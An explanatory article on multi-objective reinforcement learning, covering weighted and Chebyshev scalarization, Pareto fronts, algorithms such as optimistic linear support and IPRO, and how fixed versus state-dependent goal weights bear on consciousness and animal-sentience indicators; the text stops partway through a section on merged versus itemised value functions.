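# Multi-objective reinforcement learning and context-dependent weighting of goals

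## What is multi-objective reinforcement learning, and why does it come up in work on consciousness?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that a designer attaches to events in the agent's surroundings, such as points for winning a game or a penalty for crashing a drone. The agent normally gets one such number at each step, but in multi-objective reinforcement learning it gets several, one for each goal, and something has to determine how much each goal counts.

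Problems of this kind are common. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operators want plenty of power, enough water for the farmers downstream and no floods. Storing water through the winter helps the farmers in summer but raises the lake and with it the risk of flooding, so no setting of the dam gates is best for everyone.

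The subject also comes up in research on whether AI systems could be conscious. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) lists properties that would make consciousness in a machine more likely, and one concerns how an agent responds to competing goals. The model case is an animal with several bodily needs at once. Multi-objective reinforcement learning is the part of computer science that builds agents with several goals, so it is a natural place to look for machines with this property and for a clearer idea of what the property is.

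### Reinforcement learning with one reward

In a simple example, an artificial animal is on a narrow path, with a berry bush three moves to its left. For now, only food counts, and reaching the bush brings a reward of 10.

The *state* describes the situation at a given moment, here the agent's position on the path. The *actions* available to the agent are stepping left and stepping right. After each action the environment moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance, and the agent receives its reward. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action based on what it observes or remembers. "Always step left" is a policy, and so is "step left nine times out of ten".

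Researchers usually describe this as a Markov decision process. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the standard ingredients: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward and a discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. An animal's hunger depends on what it ate earlier, so such a model can account for hunger only if hunger is part of the state.

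The agent's aim is the largest total of rewards over an episode, the *return*. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the 10 units of food that arrive on the third move are worth $10 \times 0.9^2 = 8.1$ at the start. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, and it makes the agent favour earlier rewards over later ones.

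The algorithms rely mainly on two further quantities. The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the agent's expected return if it starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The *Q-value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is its expected return if it first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy can act without planning, by choosing the available action with the highest Q-value.

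It has to learn those numbers first. In Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, the agent starts from arbitrary guesses and corrects one of them after every move:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the old guess and a better-informed one, which is the reward received plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the new state $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the guess moves. At first only the step that ends at the bush acquires a high Q-value. On later attempts the step before it does too, and so on back along the path. When there are too many states to list, a neural network estimates the Q-values instead.

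### From one reward to a vector of rewards

We can now add a pond one move to the right, where the agent can get 6 units of water, and end the episode at the first meal or drink. The reward becomes a *reward vector*, a list with one entry per goal. Arriving at the bush yields (10, 0), arriving at the pond yields (0, 6), and every other move yields (0, 0).

The return, the value function and the Q-values are now vectors, and the earlier definitions apply to each entry separately. Heading left and continuing to the bush has a Q-value of (8.1, 0), while stepping right has a Q-value of (0, 6).

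The rule of choosing the highest value does not carry over to vector rewards. Hayes and colleagues point out that with a single reward, either one of two policies is better or they tie. With vectors, one policy may be better for food and worse for water, and the numbers alone don't determine which is better overall. The agent needs a function that turns a vector into a single number. Such a function is called a *scalarization*, and a scalarization that expresses what somebody wants from the rewards is a *utility function*.

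The commonest choice is a weighted sum. Each goal gets a *weight*, and Hayes and colleagues define it exactly: it specifies how much one unit of value on that goal contributes to the total. In *From Intents to Actions* (2026), a paper on automated communication networks, the same recipe appears for Q-values. The agent multiplies each entry of the vector $Q(s,a)$ by its weight, adds up the results and compares actions by their totals. For the agent on the path this gives:

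| Weight on food | Weight on water | Total for heading left | Total for stepping right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 7.29 | 0.60 | bush |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.05 | 3.00 | bush |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 3.65 | 3.30 | bush |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 3.24 | 3.60 | pond |

A weight works like a price. In the last row a unit of water is worth one and a half units of food, and only such ratios affect the choice. By convention the weights add up to 1, which costs nothing, since doubling all of them would leave every decision as it was. (Engineers also speak of "weights" when they mean the trained numbers inside a neural network. "Parameters" is the better word for those, because the two have nothing to do with each other.)

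An agent's behaviour does not change in proportion to its weights, so a weight of 0.9 on food does not mean that the agent will spend nine tenths of its effort on eating. In the table, the agent's behaviour stays the same between weights of 0.9 and 0.45, then reverses between 0.45 and 0.4. Hayes and colleagues note that doubling the weight on a power station's output will not, in general, double the output. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work by Vamplew and colleagues in which small adjustments to the weights changed an agent's behaviour drastically.

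The weights affect learning as well as choice. The Q-learning update uses the value of the best action in the new state, and when values are vectors, which action is best depends on the weights. An agent's learned Q-vectors therefore estimate what will follow if it keeps acting according to the weights used in training. If a designer later changes the weights, those estimates may be wrong because the agent will act differently.

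The designer usually fixes the weights in advance and then adjusts them by trial and error, according to *Objective-Behavior Alignment*. Hayes and colleagues raise several objections to this, including that the designer tries only a handful of weightings and may miss a much better one, and that combining everything into one number hides the reasons for a decision. Suppose a household robot smashes a vase and its owner asks why it did not swerve. An agent with a single reward could report only that swerving would have lowered its value by some amount. An agent with separate rewards could show that swerving would have saved the vase but slightly raised the chance of bumping into the dog. The owner could then dispute either the estimate of that risk or the importance attached to it.

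Their last complaint, that people's preferences change, is the most relevant to competing goals. A commuter who normally balances cost against speed will want speed on the morning of an important meeting. An agent with one built-in trade-off would need retraining for that, while an agent built for several objectives can switch to another policy. In this example, the change comes from a user whose preferences have shifted while the task stays the same. A thirsty animal's priorities change because its body has changed, and researchers on consciousness are interested in this second kind of change.

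### The agency indicator

Butlin and colleagues call a system conscious if it has subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. They list fourteen "indicator properties". Most come from a particular scientific theory, such as global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to a shared store of limited capacity whose contents are available to the whole system. The agency indicator, AE-1, instead draws some support from several of the theories and from philosophers who argue independently that only an agent could be conscious.

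The first part of AE-1 is "Learning from feedback and selecting outputs so as to pursue goals", which the second part qualifies with "especially where this involves flexible responsiveness to competing goals".

The first part is easy to satisfy, and Butlin and colleagues call their criteria for agency relatively minimal. A system's outputs must affect its later inputs, it must select outputs because they bring a goal closer, and it must have learned to do this. The image classifier AlexNet fails the first condition, since the label it gives one picture does not affect which picture comes next. A thermostat fails the third, because its designer fixed its responses. The agent on the path meets all three once it has learned its Q-values, and so does nearly every other reinforcement learning system. Butlin and colleagues accept this consequence and regard ordinary reinforcement learning as arguably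 sufficient for the first part.

Multi-objective methods are relevant to the second part, flexible responsiveness to competing goals. Butlin and colleagues hold that this responsiveness raises the probability of consciousness more than agency alone does. The clause draws on the example of an animal balancing several homeostatic drives, which keep quantities such as body temperature or water content near a set level. The animal has to set priorities among these drives and change them as its circumstances change.

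Butlin and colleagues mean "raises the probability" literally. They treat each indicator as evidence that should shift a person's credence, or degree of belief, that a system is conscious. They do not claim that any one indicator is necessary for consciousness, or that some number of them would prove it. Their working assumption is computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. They adopt it largely because it lets findings about human brains carry over to machines. A later journal article, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), also uses indicators to inform credences. A 2026 commentary, *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, spells out the reasoning using Bayes' rule. The odds that a system is conscious, after one observes an indicator, equal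 the earlier odds multiplied by how many times more probable the indicator is in conscious systems than in unconscious ones. Someone who starts at 1 per cent and thinks the indicator three times as probable in conscious systems should therefore move to about 3 per cent. The commentary objects that such figures are not calibrated, and it is hard to see how they could be at present, because checking them would require a set of AI systems already known to be conscious or not. Biological naturalists reject computational functionalism. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains in *Consciousness and AI*, they think consciousness needs a living, organic substrate, so no arrangement of weights in a conventional computer would be enough.

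### Two ways for goals to be flexible

"Flexible" can mean two things here, and Butlin and colleagues separate them, following advocates of a theory that links consciousness to open-ended associative learning.

An agent may be able to learn new goals. One example is classical conditioning, in which an animal comes to value something new because it accompanies something the animal already values. If a bell rings whenever the bush bears fruit, the animal may come to seek out the bell. Q-learning does something similar when it passes value back from the bush to the steps leading up to it, though arguably this gives the agent a better route to an old goal rather than a new goal.

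Alternatively, an agent may value the same goals differently as its needs change. For example, an agent that wants only food and water might value water more than food after a long time without drinking. The entries in its reward vector stay the same while the weights on them change, or at least something happens that has the same effect.

Butlin and colleagues find better arguments for a link with consciousness in the second case. These arguments concern how an agent would have to compare unlike needs. They also remark that even very simple agents can usually learn habits or undergo classical conditioning.

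The agent on the path shows a little of the second kind of flexibility even with its weights fixed at one half each, because its choices depend on its surroundings. It walks to a bush three moves away, but if the bush is six moves away it turns to the pond, because the bush's discounted value, $10 \times 0.9^5$, is about 5.9, just under the 6 units of water next to it. But its state doesn't include thirst, so it would make the same choice after two days without water as after a long drink.

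The implementations that Butlin and colleagues mention do not settle how much is needed. In a proposal by Dulberg and colleagues (2023), separate modules each learn to maximise their own reward and score every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. The total is a plain sum, with no weights that change. But if each module handles one bodily need and incurs large penalties when that need is far from its set point, the scores can change with the state of the body. An agent's past may also matter. Hayes and colleagues cite White (1982), who showed that an agent with several objectives can gain by considering the rewards it has already collected as well as its current state.

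Are fixed weights enough for flexible responsiveness to competing goals, or must the weights change with the agent's state, its history, and circumstances it never met in training?

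## What can a weighted sum of rewards choose, and what can it never choose?

Hayes and colleagues open their guide by complaining that most research on planning and reinforcement learning assumes either a single goal or several goals that a simple linear combination can handle. Their complaint is mathematically sound, because some sensible compromises lose to another policy under every choice of weights.

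*Linear scalarization* is the weighted sum from the previous section, now applied to whole policies instead of single actions. If policy $\pi$ earns the return vector $\mathbf{V}^\pi = (V_1^\pi, \dots, V_n^\pi)$ on average, and the weights are $w_1, \dots, w_n$, none of them negative, its score is

$$u(\mathbf{V}^\pi) = w_1 V_1^\pi + w_2 V_2^\pi + \dots + w_n V_n^\pi$$

and the best policy is the one with the highest score.

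### A compromise that no weights pick

Suppose the agent on the path now has a whole day to eat and drink. A full day at the bush yields 10 units of food and a full day at the pond yields 10 units of water. There are three policies:

- A stays at the bush and returns (10, 0).
- B divides the day between bush and pond, loses a fifth of it to walking, and returns (4, 4).
- C stays at the pond and returns (0, 10).

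To decide whether B is a reasonable policy without settling how much food is worth in water, researchers use *Pareto dominance*. One return vector dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and strictly better on at least one:

$$\mathbf{V} \succ \mathbf{V}' \iff V_i \ge V_i' \text{ for all } i, \text{ and } V_j > V_j' \text{ for some } j$$

B would dominate a policy that returned (4, 3), and nobody who wants both food and water would prefer that policy to B. Neither A nor C dominates B, because A returns less water than B and C returns less food. The *Pareto front* consists of the return vectors that no other policy's vector dominates, and here it contains the vectors of all three policies.

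Some people would want B. Someone who scores a day by whichever was scarcer, food or water, would give B a 4 and the other two a 0.

Let $w$ be the weight on food, so that $1-w$ is the weight on water. A scores $10w$, C scores $10(1-w)$, and B scores $4w + 4(1-w) = 4$ whatever the weights are. The scores of A and C add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, and B never has the highest score.

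Each policy can be plotted as a point, with food on the horizontal axis and water on the vertical axis. All points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and a higher score moves the line outwards. The best policy is the last point that the line touches. B lies in a dent between A and C, so whatever the weights, the line touches A or C after it has passed B.

If the bush ran low by midday, half a day there might be nearly as good as a full one. A policy D that divides the day could then return (6, 6). D scores 6 under all weights, so it beats both A and C whenever the weight on food is between 0.4 and 0.6. A weighted sum can therefore pick a compromise, but only if its returns lie above the straight line between those of A and C.

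A *convex coverage set* is a set of policies that contains a best one for every possible weighted sum. In symbols, a set $S$ qualifies if

$$\text{for every } \mathbf{w} \text{ there is a } \pi \in S \text{ with } \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \ge \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \text{ for all policies } \pi'$$

For the original three policies, A and C are enough to form a convex coverage set. Convex coverage sets are often much smaller than Pareto fronts, so they are easier to compute and store, and they still include a best policy for anyone whose preferences are a weighted sum.

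### Tossing a coin between policies

The agent could also toss a coin each morning and follow A all day on heads and C all day on tails. Its average return is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10, 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0, 10) = (5, 5)$$

which dominates B. The coin-tosser gains because it never spends part of the day walking.

The same calculation works for a coin with any bias. If the agent follows A with probability $p$ and C otherwise, its average return is $(10p,\ 10(1-p))$, which traces the straight line from C to A as $p$ runs from 0 to 1. B lies below that line. Mixing policies always fills in dents in this way, so B is no longer on the front once random mixtures are allowed. Hayes and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Vamplew and colleagues that a convex coverage set is then enough to build a best policy for any utility function that increases with every goal, including nonlinear ones. In *It's a matter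 of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) describe this geometrically, with deterministic policies as the corners and mixtures filling the gaps between them.

This works only on average. On any given day the coin-tosser has either nothing to drink or nothing to eat, so B may still be the better policy if each day matters.

A weighted sum also gives the agent no reason to toss the coin between A and C. With equal weights, A, C and every mixture of them score 5, and with any other weights, either A or C alone scores highest. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, showed this in a small problem with four states and two actions that allowed random policies. They computed the best policy for each of 100 weightings and found only the corners of the front.

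Randomness is sometimes unacceptable anyway. Hayes and colleagues give the example of patients, who would probably object if a doctor picked their medicine at random. An agent with a memory can sometimes do without the coin, as Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2024), in *Divide and Conquer*, show with a delivery robot. At each step the robot either collects a package, for a reward of (3, 0), or delivers one, for (0, 3). If it has no memory and no randomness, it can only collect forever or deliver forever. If it remembers its last action it can alternate, which returns

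$$\left(\frac{3}{1-\gamma^2},\ \frac{3\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\right)$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, the alternating policy has a return of about (15.8, 14.2), compared with (30, 0) for collecting forever. This return lies exactly on the line between the two extremes. Choosing between the extremes by coin toss would also give an expected return on that line.

### Targets, thresholds and rankings

Other scalarizations can pick B directly. *Chebyshev scalarization* starts from a target point $\mathbf{z}$, usually the best achievable value on each goal taken separately. It measures how far a policy falls short on each goal, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and keeps only the largest:

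$$d(\mathbf{V}) = \max_i\, w_i\,(z_i - V_i)$$

The best policy has the smallest $d$. With the target (10, 10) and equal weights, A misses by 10 units of water and C by 10 units of food, so both have a distance of 5. B misses by 6 on each goal and has a distance of 3, so it wins, as it does for any weight on food between 0.375 and 0.625. A weight in this formula measures how serious a shortfall is, rather than setting the rate at which food trades for water, and a surplus of food cannot make up for a severe lack of water.

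A designer can also set *thresholds*, maximising one goal while requiring minimum amounts of the others. "As much food as possible, with at least 3 units of water" rules out A and leaves B ahead of C. (With random mixtures available, a coin that picks A seven times in ten does better still, at (7, 3).)

*Lexicographic order* ranks the goals and uses a lower one only to break ties on higher ones. If food comes first, A wins despite its lack of water. Designers can make this less strict by setting an amount of a goal that counts as enough. If water comes first but only the first 3 units count, B and C tie on water and B wins on food.

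| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights (higher is better) | 5 | 4 | 5 | A or C |
| Chebyshev distance to (10, 10), equal weights (lower is better) | 5 | 3 | 5 | B |
| Most food, given at least 3 units of water | ruled out | 4 | 0 | B |
| Food first, water only to break ties | 10 | 4 | 0 | A |

Chebyshev scalarization has its own defect because it counts only the largest weighted shortfall. Under equal weights, (4, 4) and (4, 6) tie, although the second dominates the first. Röpke and colleagues add a small multiple of the weighted sum, which breaks such ties in favor of the dominating point.

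Kubo and colleagues use a smooth version of the formula, in which the largest shortfall dominates the result but the others still count a little. They prove that, for problems with finitely many states and actions and with random policies available, each set of positive weights has exactly one best return vector, which is on the Pareto front. Every point on the front is also the best return vector for some set of weights. As long as no weight gets too close to zero, a small change in the weights changes the returns by only a limited amount. With the weighted sum, by contrast, moving the weight on food from 0.49 to 0.51 takes the agent from all water to all food. The proofs do not extend to neural networks.

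Weighted sums remain common despite these alternatives, mainly for computational reasons. The weighted sum of a whole day's rewards equals the total of the weighted rewards at each step, so a designer can merge the rewards into one number per step and run ordinary Q-learning. A Chebyshev distance can't be split into steps this way. *MO-Playground* (2026), a package for training simulated robots quickly on graphics processors, uses a weighted sum for convenience and finds convex fronts, meaning fronts without dents.

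### How algorithms find a set of policies

If nobody knows the right weights in advance, an algorithm can compute a set of policies and postpone the decision. Hayes and colleagues describe a case where this helped. Engineers had trained a controller for a wet clutch, which should engage quickly and smoothly, using a single reward that combined both aims, and the results were acceptable. In a later study of the same task, researchers tried several utility functions with various settings and found policies better than the original ones.

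**Optimistic linear support** builds a convex coverage set one policy at a time. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, call it a state-of-the-art technique for this. Suppose the available policies are A, C and the improved compromise D, which returns (6, 6), and the algorithm has found none of them yet.

1. It trains one policy for food alone and one for water alone. This produces A and C.
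2. It computes the *corner weights*, at which the lead passes from one policy found so far to another. A and C tie at a weight of 0.5 on food, where both score 5. If a missing policy could improve the set at all, the improvement is largest at one of these corners, so no other weights need checking.
3. It trains a policy for the weight 0.5 and finds D, which scores 6.
4. D ties with C at 0.4 and with A at 0.6. The algorithm trains at these two new corners, finds nothing better, and stops.

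The algorithm is "optimistic" because it first visits the corner where the possible improvement is greatest. The best achievable score is a convex function of the weights, so between two weightings with known best scores it cannot rise above the straight line joining those scores. After step 1 the bound at 0.5 is 10, so the score there could improve by at most 5. Once the algorithm has found D, the bound at 0.6 is 6.8 and the known score is 6, so a designer who can tolerate an error of 0.8 may stop there.

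If every training run finds a best policy for its weights, the final set is a complete convex coverage set. Training a neural network doesn't guarantee a best policy, so in practice the set may be incomplete. On the original A, B and C, the algorithm would train at a weight of 0.5, get A or C again, and stop without finding B.

**Evolutionary and decomposition methods** work on many candidates at once. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of solutions, varies them and retains the promising ones. Decomposition splits the problem into many single-goal problems, each with its own weights or target point. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (Felten, Talbi and Danoy, 2023) sets out a general scheme in which problems with similar weights exchange information, since their solutions probably have much in common. An archive stores the policies that no other policy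 dominates, and the algorithm can adjust the weights in response to the front found so far. The archive could contain B if the search happened to find it. These methods generally approximate the front, without a proof that it is complete.

*Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents C-MORL, an algorithm that combines weights with thresholds. The algorithm first trains a few policies with fixed weights, such as six settings spaced evenly between two goals. It then selects the policies with the widest gaps around them on the front and extends each in several directions. Each extension improves one goal while requiring the others to keep at least a set share of their latest returns (90 per cent worked best on a simulated four-legged robot). Liu and colleagues prove that strict enough thresholds lead to a point on the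 Pareto front, but they consider those thresholds impractical and use looser ones, so the proof doesn't cover the algorithm they run.

**The divide-and-conquer method** of Röpke and colleagues, called IPRO, can find policies in dents and has a guarantee for the whole front. It relies on a subroutine, the *Pareto oracle*. Given a point, the oracle either returns a policy that beats the point on every goal and that no other policy beats on every goal, or reports that there is none. Applied to A, B and C, the method runs as follows:

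1. It maximises each goal separately and finds A and C. Anything still missing must lie in the square between (0, 0) and (10, 10).
2. It queries the oracle with (0, 0). Only B has more than nothing of both goods, so the oracle returns B. The algorithm can now discard everything that B dominates. It can also rule out everything better than B on both goals, because the oracle would not have returned B if such a policy existed.
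3. Two regions remain, one with more food than B and one with more water. The algorithm queries the oracle with (4, 0), then with (0, 4). The oracle finds nothing, and the search is over.

At every stage, the corners of the unexplored regions set an upper bound on how far any missing policy can be from the ones already found. In this example, the bound is 10 before step 2, 4 after it, and 0 at the end. Röpke and colleagues prove that the bound never rises and that it falls within any tolerance above zero after finitely many queries.

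The number of queries can be large, however. With each goal ranging over 10 units and a tolerance of 1, the formula gives at most $10^2 - 9^2 = 19$ queries for two goals, but $10^5 - 9^5 = 40{,}951$ for five. The proof also assumes a reliable oracle. In the experiments, the oracle is a neural network that maximises a Chebyshev score, and it can miss policies. The algorithm corrects its records if a later result exposes a mistake, but otherwise the mistake remains.

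### Scoring a front

The usual score for a set of policies is its *hypervolume*. For two goals this is an area. Draw a rectangle from a fixed reference point $\mathbf{r}$ to each policy's return vector, and measure the area that the rectangles cover together:

$$HV(F; \mathbf{r}) = \text{volume of } \bigcup_{\mathbf{v} \in F} [\mathbf{r}, \mathbf{v}]$$

Hypervolume grows when policies improve and when they cover more of the possible trade-offs. *LEMUR* (2026) describes it as the only common measure that is always higher for a set of policies that dominates another, and *PA2D-MORL* (2026) relies on it for the same reason.

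Its weakness is the reference point, as Röpke and colleagues warn and as *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes. The three policies show how much it can matter:

| Reference point | A and C | B alone | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| (−1, −1) | 21 | 25 | 37 |
| (−10, −10) | 300 | 196 | 316 |

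Adding B to the pair A and C always increases the hypervolume by an area of 16. At first this is the entire score, but as the reference point moves away, it becomes a gain of about 5 per cent, and the pair comes to score higher than B alone. A percentage improvement in hypervolume therefore means little unless the reference point is known.

*Expected utility* is an alternative that needs no reference point. It is the average weighted score over many randomly drawn weightings, using the policy that the method supplies for each one. It gives no credit for a policy that is never the best under any weighting. If all weightings are equally likely, A and C together score 7.5, and adding B doesn't change that. Researchers also report *sparsity*, which measures the gaps between neighbouring policies on the front. Lower sparsity is supposed to be better, but *LEMUR* points out that a front that has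 collapsed to a single policy gets an excellent sparsity score.

### What recent methods report

Röpke and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether dents matter. They used Deep Sea Treasure, a standard benchmark in which a submarine looks for treasure while saving fuel, and some of the best compromises lie in dents. They measured the distance from each method's results to the worst-covered point on the best front any method found. IPRO had a distance of zero with two of the three learning algorithms tested. GPI-LS and Envelope, two leading methods based on weighted sums, averaged 5.2 and 28.6.

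The weighted-sum methods did better on Minecart, a mining task whose creators designed its Pareto front to have no dents. They scored 0.42, against 0.54 for the best version of IPRO (lower is better). IPRO also tends to need more training data, because it learns one policy at a time. A front without dents suits weighted sums, but a designer facing a new task may not know whether its front has any.

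Liu and colleagues tested C-MORL on ten benchmarks. It had the highest hypervolume on all ten, by up to 35 per cent, and the highest expected utility on nine. On one benchmark, a building's heating system with nine goals, three of the five other methods failed to finish within 100 hours.

Kubo and colleagues later compared six methods, including C-MORL and their own, on eight tasks with discrete actions. Their method had the best average rank for hypervolume, 1.75, and plain linear scalarization had the worst, 4.25. C-MORL averaged 4.12, the same as CAPQL, an older method that it had beaten on all seven tasks where Liu and colleagues compared the two. Those seven tasks had continuous actions, which may explain the difference, but the result is a reason not to expect a ranking from one set of benchmarks to hold on another. On expected utility, Kubo and colleagues' method led only slightly,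 with an average rank of 3.12 against 3.38 for the runner-up and overlapping margins of error.

*Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes FP2, one of the newest methods that learn only from recorded behaviour. Yang and colleagues trained FP2 on D4MORL, a collection of 1.8 million recordings from six simulated robot tasks. They removed 30 per cent of the data to leave gaps in the range of weights, then tested whether FP2 could fill them. In the main comparison, FP2 had a higher hypervolume than MODULI, the previous leader, on 11 of 12 tasks. Across all 36 comparisons, the median improvement was about 1 per cent in hypervolume and 29 per cent in sparsity. Yang and colleagues conclude that FP2 mainly covers the front more fully and evenly, since the quality of the recordings limits how far out any policy can reach.

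### Someone else makes the choice

All these algorithms produce a set of policies, or a single network that can behave like any of them, but they don't determine which one to use. Hayes and colleagues treat this choice as a separate step with its own design problems. For example, the operators of a wind farm would look through control strategies that range from maximum power to minimum turbine wear, and pick one. When there are too many to look through, a program can ask the user to compare a few options and use the answers to build a statistical model of the user's preferences.

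Liu and colleagues automate the step with C-MORL, which takes a user's weights and runs the stored policy with the highest weighted sum. But this brings back the original limitation, because even if the stored set contained B, C-MORL would never select it, whatever the weights.

The user still has to supply the weights, and a week of following A without a drink does nothing to change them.

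## Is a fixed weighted sum of rewards a real trade-off?

An agent with fixed weights still gives up some of one good to get more of another, which is a trade-off in the everyday sense. Researchers who study animal minds often use the term more strictly, so it helps to have separate names for three things an agent might do.

*Exchange* is giving up some of one good for some of another at a certain rate. *Revaluation* is changing that rate as needs change, so that a hungry animal gives up more for a meal than a full one does. *Comparison* is choosing by weighing separate internal estimates of the gain or loss for each goal. A fixed weighted sum produces exchange but can't produce revaluation. Whether it involves comparison depends on how the designer builds the agent.

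### Food at the price of a shock

Suppose each unit of food adds 1 to an agent's score and each unit of electric shock takes away 0.5. The agent can accept an offer that combines the two, or refuse it and score 0. It accepts 3 units of food with 4 units of shock, because $3 - 0.5 \times 4 = 1$. It refuses 3 units of food with 8 units of shock, because $3 - 0.5 \times 8 = -1$.

The agent tolerates more shock when it gets more food. It accepts anything less than 6 units of shock for 3 units of food, and anything less than 10 for 5 units. A simple reflex would withdraw from a shock regardless of the food, but this agent accepts a shock of 4 units when it comes with 3 units of food and refuses the same shock when it comes with only 1.

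But hunger makes no difference, because the score depends only on the food and shock on offer. The last column of the table shows what would happen if hunger doubled the weight on food.

| Offer | Score with fixed weights | Score if hunger doubled the weight on food |
|---|---|---|
| 3 food, 4 shock | 1 (accept) | 4 (accept) |
| 3 food, 8 shock | −1 (refuse) | 2 (accept) |
| 1 food, 4 shock | −1 (refuse) | 0 (indifferent) |

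Economists would call food and freedom from shock *perfect substitutes* for this agent, because it always trades one for the other at the same rate, however much of either it has. A ten-pound note and two fives are perfect substitutes for most shoppers. One unit of food always makes up for two units of shock, so the agent would accept 1,999 units of shock to get 1,000 units of food, for a net gain of 0.5.

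Some animal experiments show only exchange. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, describe an experiment by Gibbons and colleagues that let bumblebees choose between a feeder on an unpleasantly hot surface and one at room temperature. When both held equally sweet liquid, nearly all the bees chose the cooler feeder. When the hot one was much sweeter, most chose it instead, and when the difference in sweetness was intermediate, the bees split more evenly. A fixed weighted sum would produce the same pattern if the weights varied a little from bee to bee.

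### What animal researchers mean by a motivational trade-off

Brown and Birch define motivational trade-offs as flexible decisions that take several conflicting motivations into account. The animal itself has to balance its motives at the time, so they exclude cases where evolution has already done the balancing. Parasitoid wasps, for example, lay their eggs in hosts such as caterpillars and have to decide when to leave one patch of hosts for another. Wasps of some species leave with a probability that depends on how many hosts they have met there. On average this rule comes close to the best compromise between staying and going, but the wasp does not have to represent the gains or losses of either.

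A stricter definition comes from the eight criteria for sentience, the capacity to feel, introduced in *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch and colleagues, 2021). As worded in *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (Crump, Browning and colleagues, 2022), the fifth criterion requires the animal to weigh the badness of a harmful or threatening stimulus against the value of a possible reward, and to decide flexibly as a result. "Flexibly" means that the animal can respond to the same harmful stimulus in different ways depending on its situation, which needn't involve planning ahead. But the animal must be flexible enough to suggest "centralized, integrative processing of information" with a common measure of value.

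Crump and colleagues apply this criterion to hermit crabs, which live in shells made by other animals. In one experiment, crabs left a preferred type of shell at 17.7 volts on average and a less preferred type at 15.0 volts. That difference is statistically significant only when testing solely for a difference in the predicted direction. A second study, with constant 8-volt shocks, found that crabs were less likely to abandon the preferred shells. Crabs that smelled a predator also tended to stay put when shocked, but so did crabs that smelled undiluted mussel, which is food, so a strong smell may just make crabs less active. Crump and colleagues have only medium confidence that hermit crabs meet the criterion.

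The animals in these experiments trade harm against reward, and a fixed weighted sum could account for the shell results if shell quality replaced food as the reward. But Crump and colleagues are interested in the trade-off as evidence of a central process that compares harm and reward on one scale. They don't require revaluation as evidence of this process, nor do they consider it sufficient. For instance, stressed crayfish avoid the lighted arms of a maze more than calm ones do. Crump and colleagues accept that the crayfish's tolerance of threats depends on its internal state, but they don't find this compelling evidence for the fifth criterion, because stress might simply make the animal more sensitive to threats.

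Even the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, is capable of revaluation. Brown and Birch explain that the worm will cross a damaging barrier of copper or fructose to reach the smell of food, and does so more readily after a few hours without eating. One or two pairs of neurons detect each chemical. Whether the worm goes forward or turns back depends on a weighted sum of these neurons' signals, which are sometimes combined in a single neuron. In a well-fed worm, a feedback loop strengthens the warning signal from fructose, and hunger suppresses that loop. The weights therefore change with the worm's needs. Yet Brown and Birch find no evidence that the worm represents the food, the danger or its own condition.

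This is a problem for Butlin and colleagues, who favour revaluation over learning new goals partly because revaluation may require a centralised architecture that integrates information about different needs. In the worm, a handful of neurons is enough. Crump and colleagues add that even a rat's spinal cord can make simple trade-offs when disconnected from the brain.

Researchers disagree about how strong the criterion is as evidence. Irvine (2022), in a commentary on Crump and colleagues, considers it strong evidence on its own. Brown and Birch think that trade-offs are not strong evidence on their own and that their value as evidence depends entirely on the mechanism behind them. The worm seems to me a good reason to agree with Brown and Birch.

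### Adding up before learning or at the moment of choice

Researchers can examine the mechanism in a program, whereas they have to infer a crab's from its behaviour. There are two ways to build an agent that trades food against shock.

The designer can compute the weighted sum of the rewards before the agent receives them. A *merged* agent that gets 3 units of food and 8 of shock then receives a single reward of −1, and it learns one Q-value for each action. An *itemised* agent receives the food and shock rewards separately, learns a Q-value for each of them for every action, and computes the weighted sum of these Q-values only when it chooses an action.

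With the same weights, both can arrive at the same behaviour. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves that, for any policy $\pi$,

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^\pi(s,a)$$

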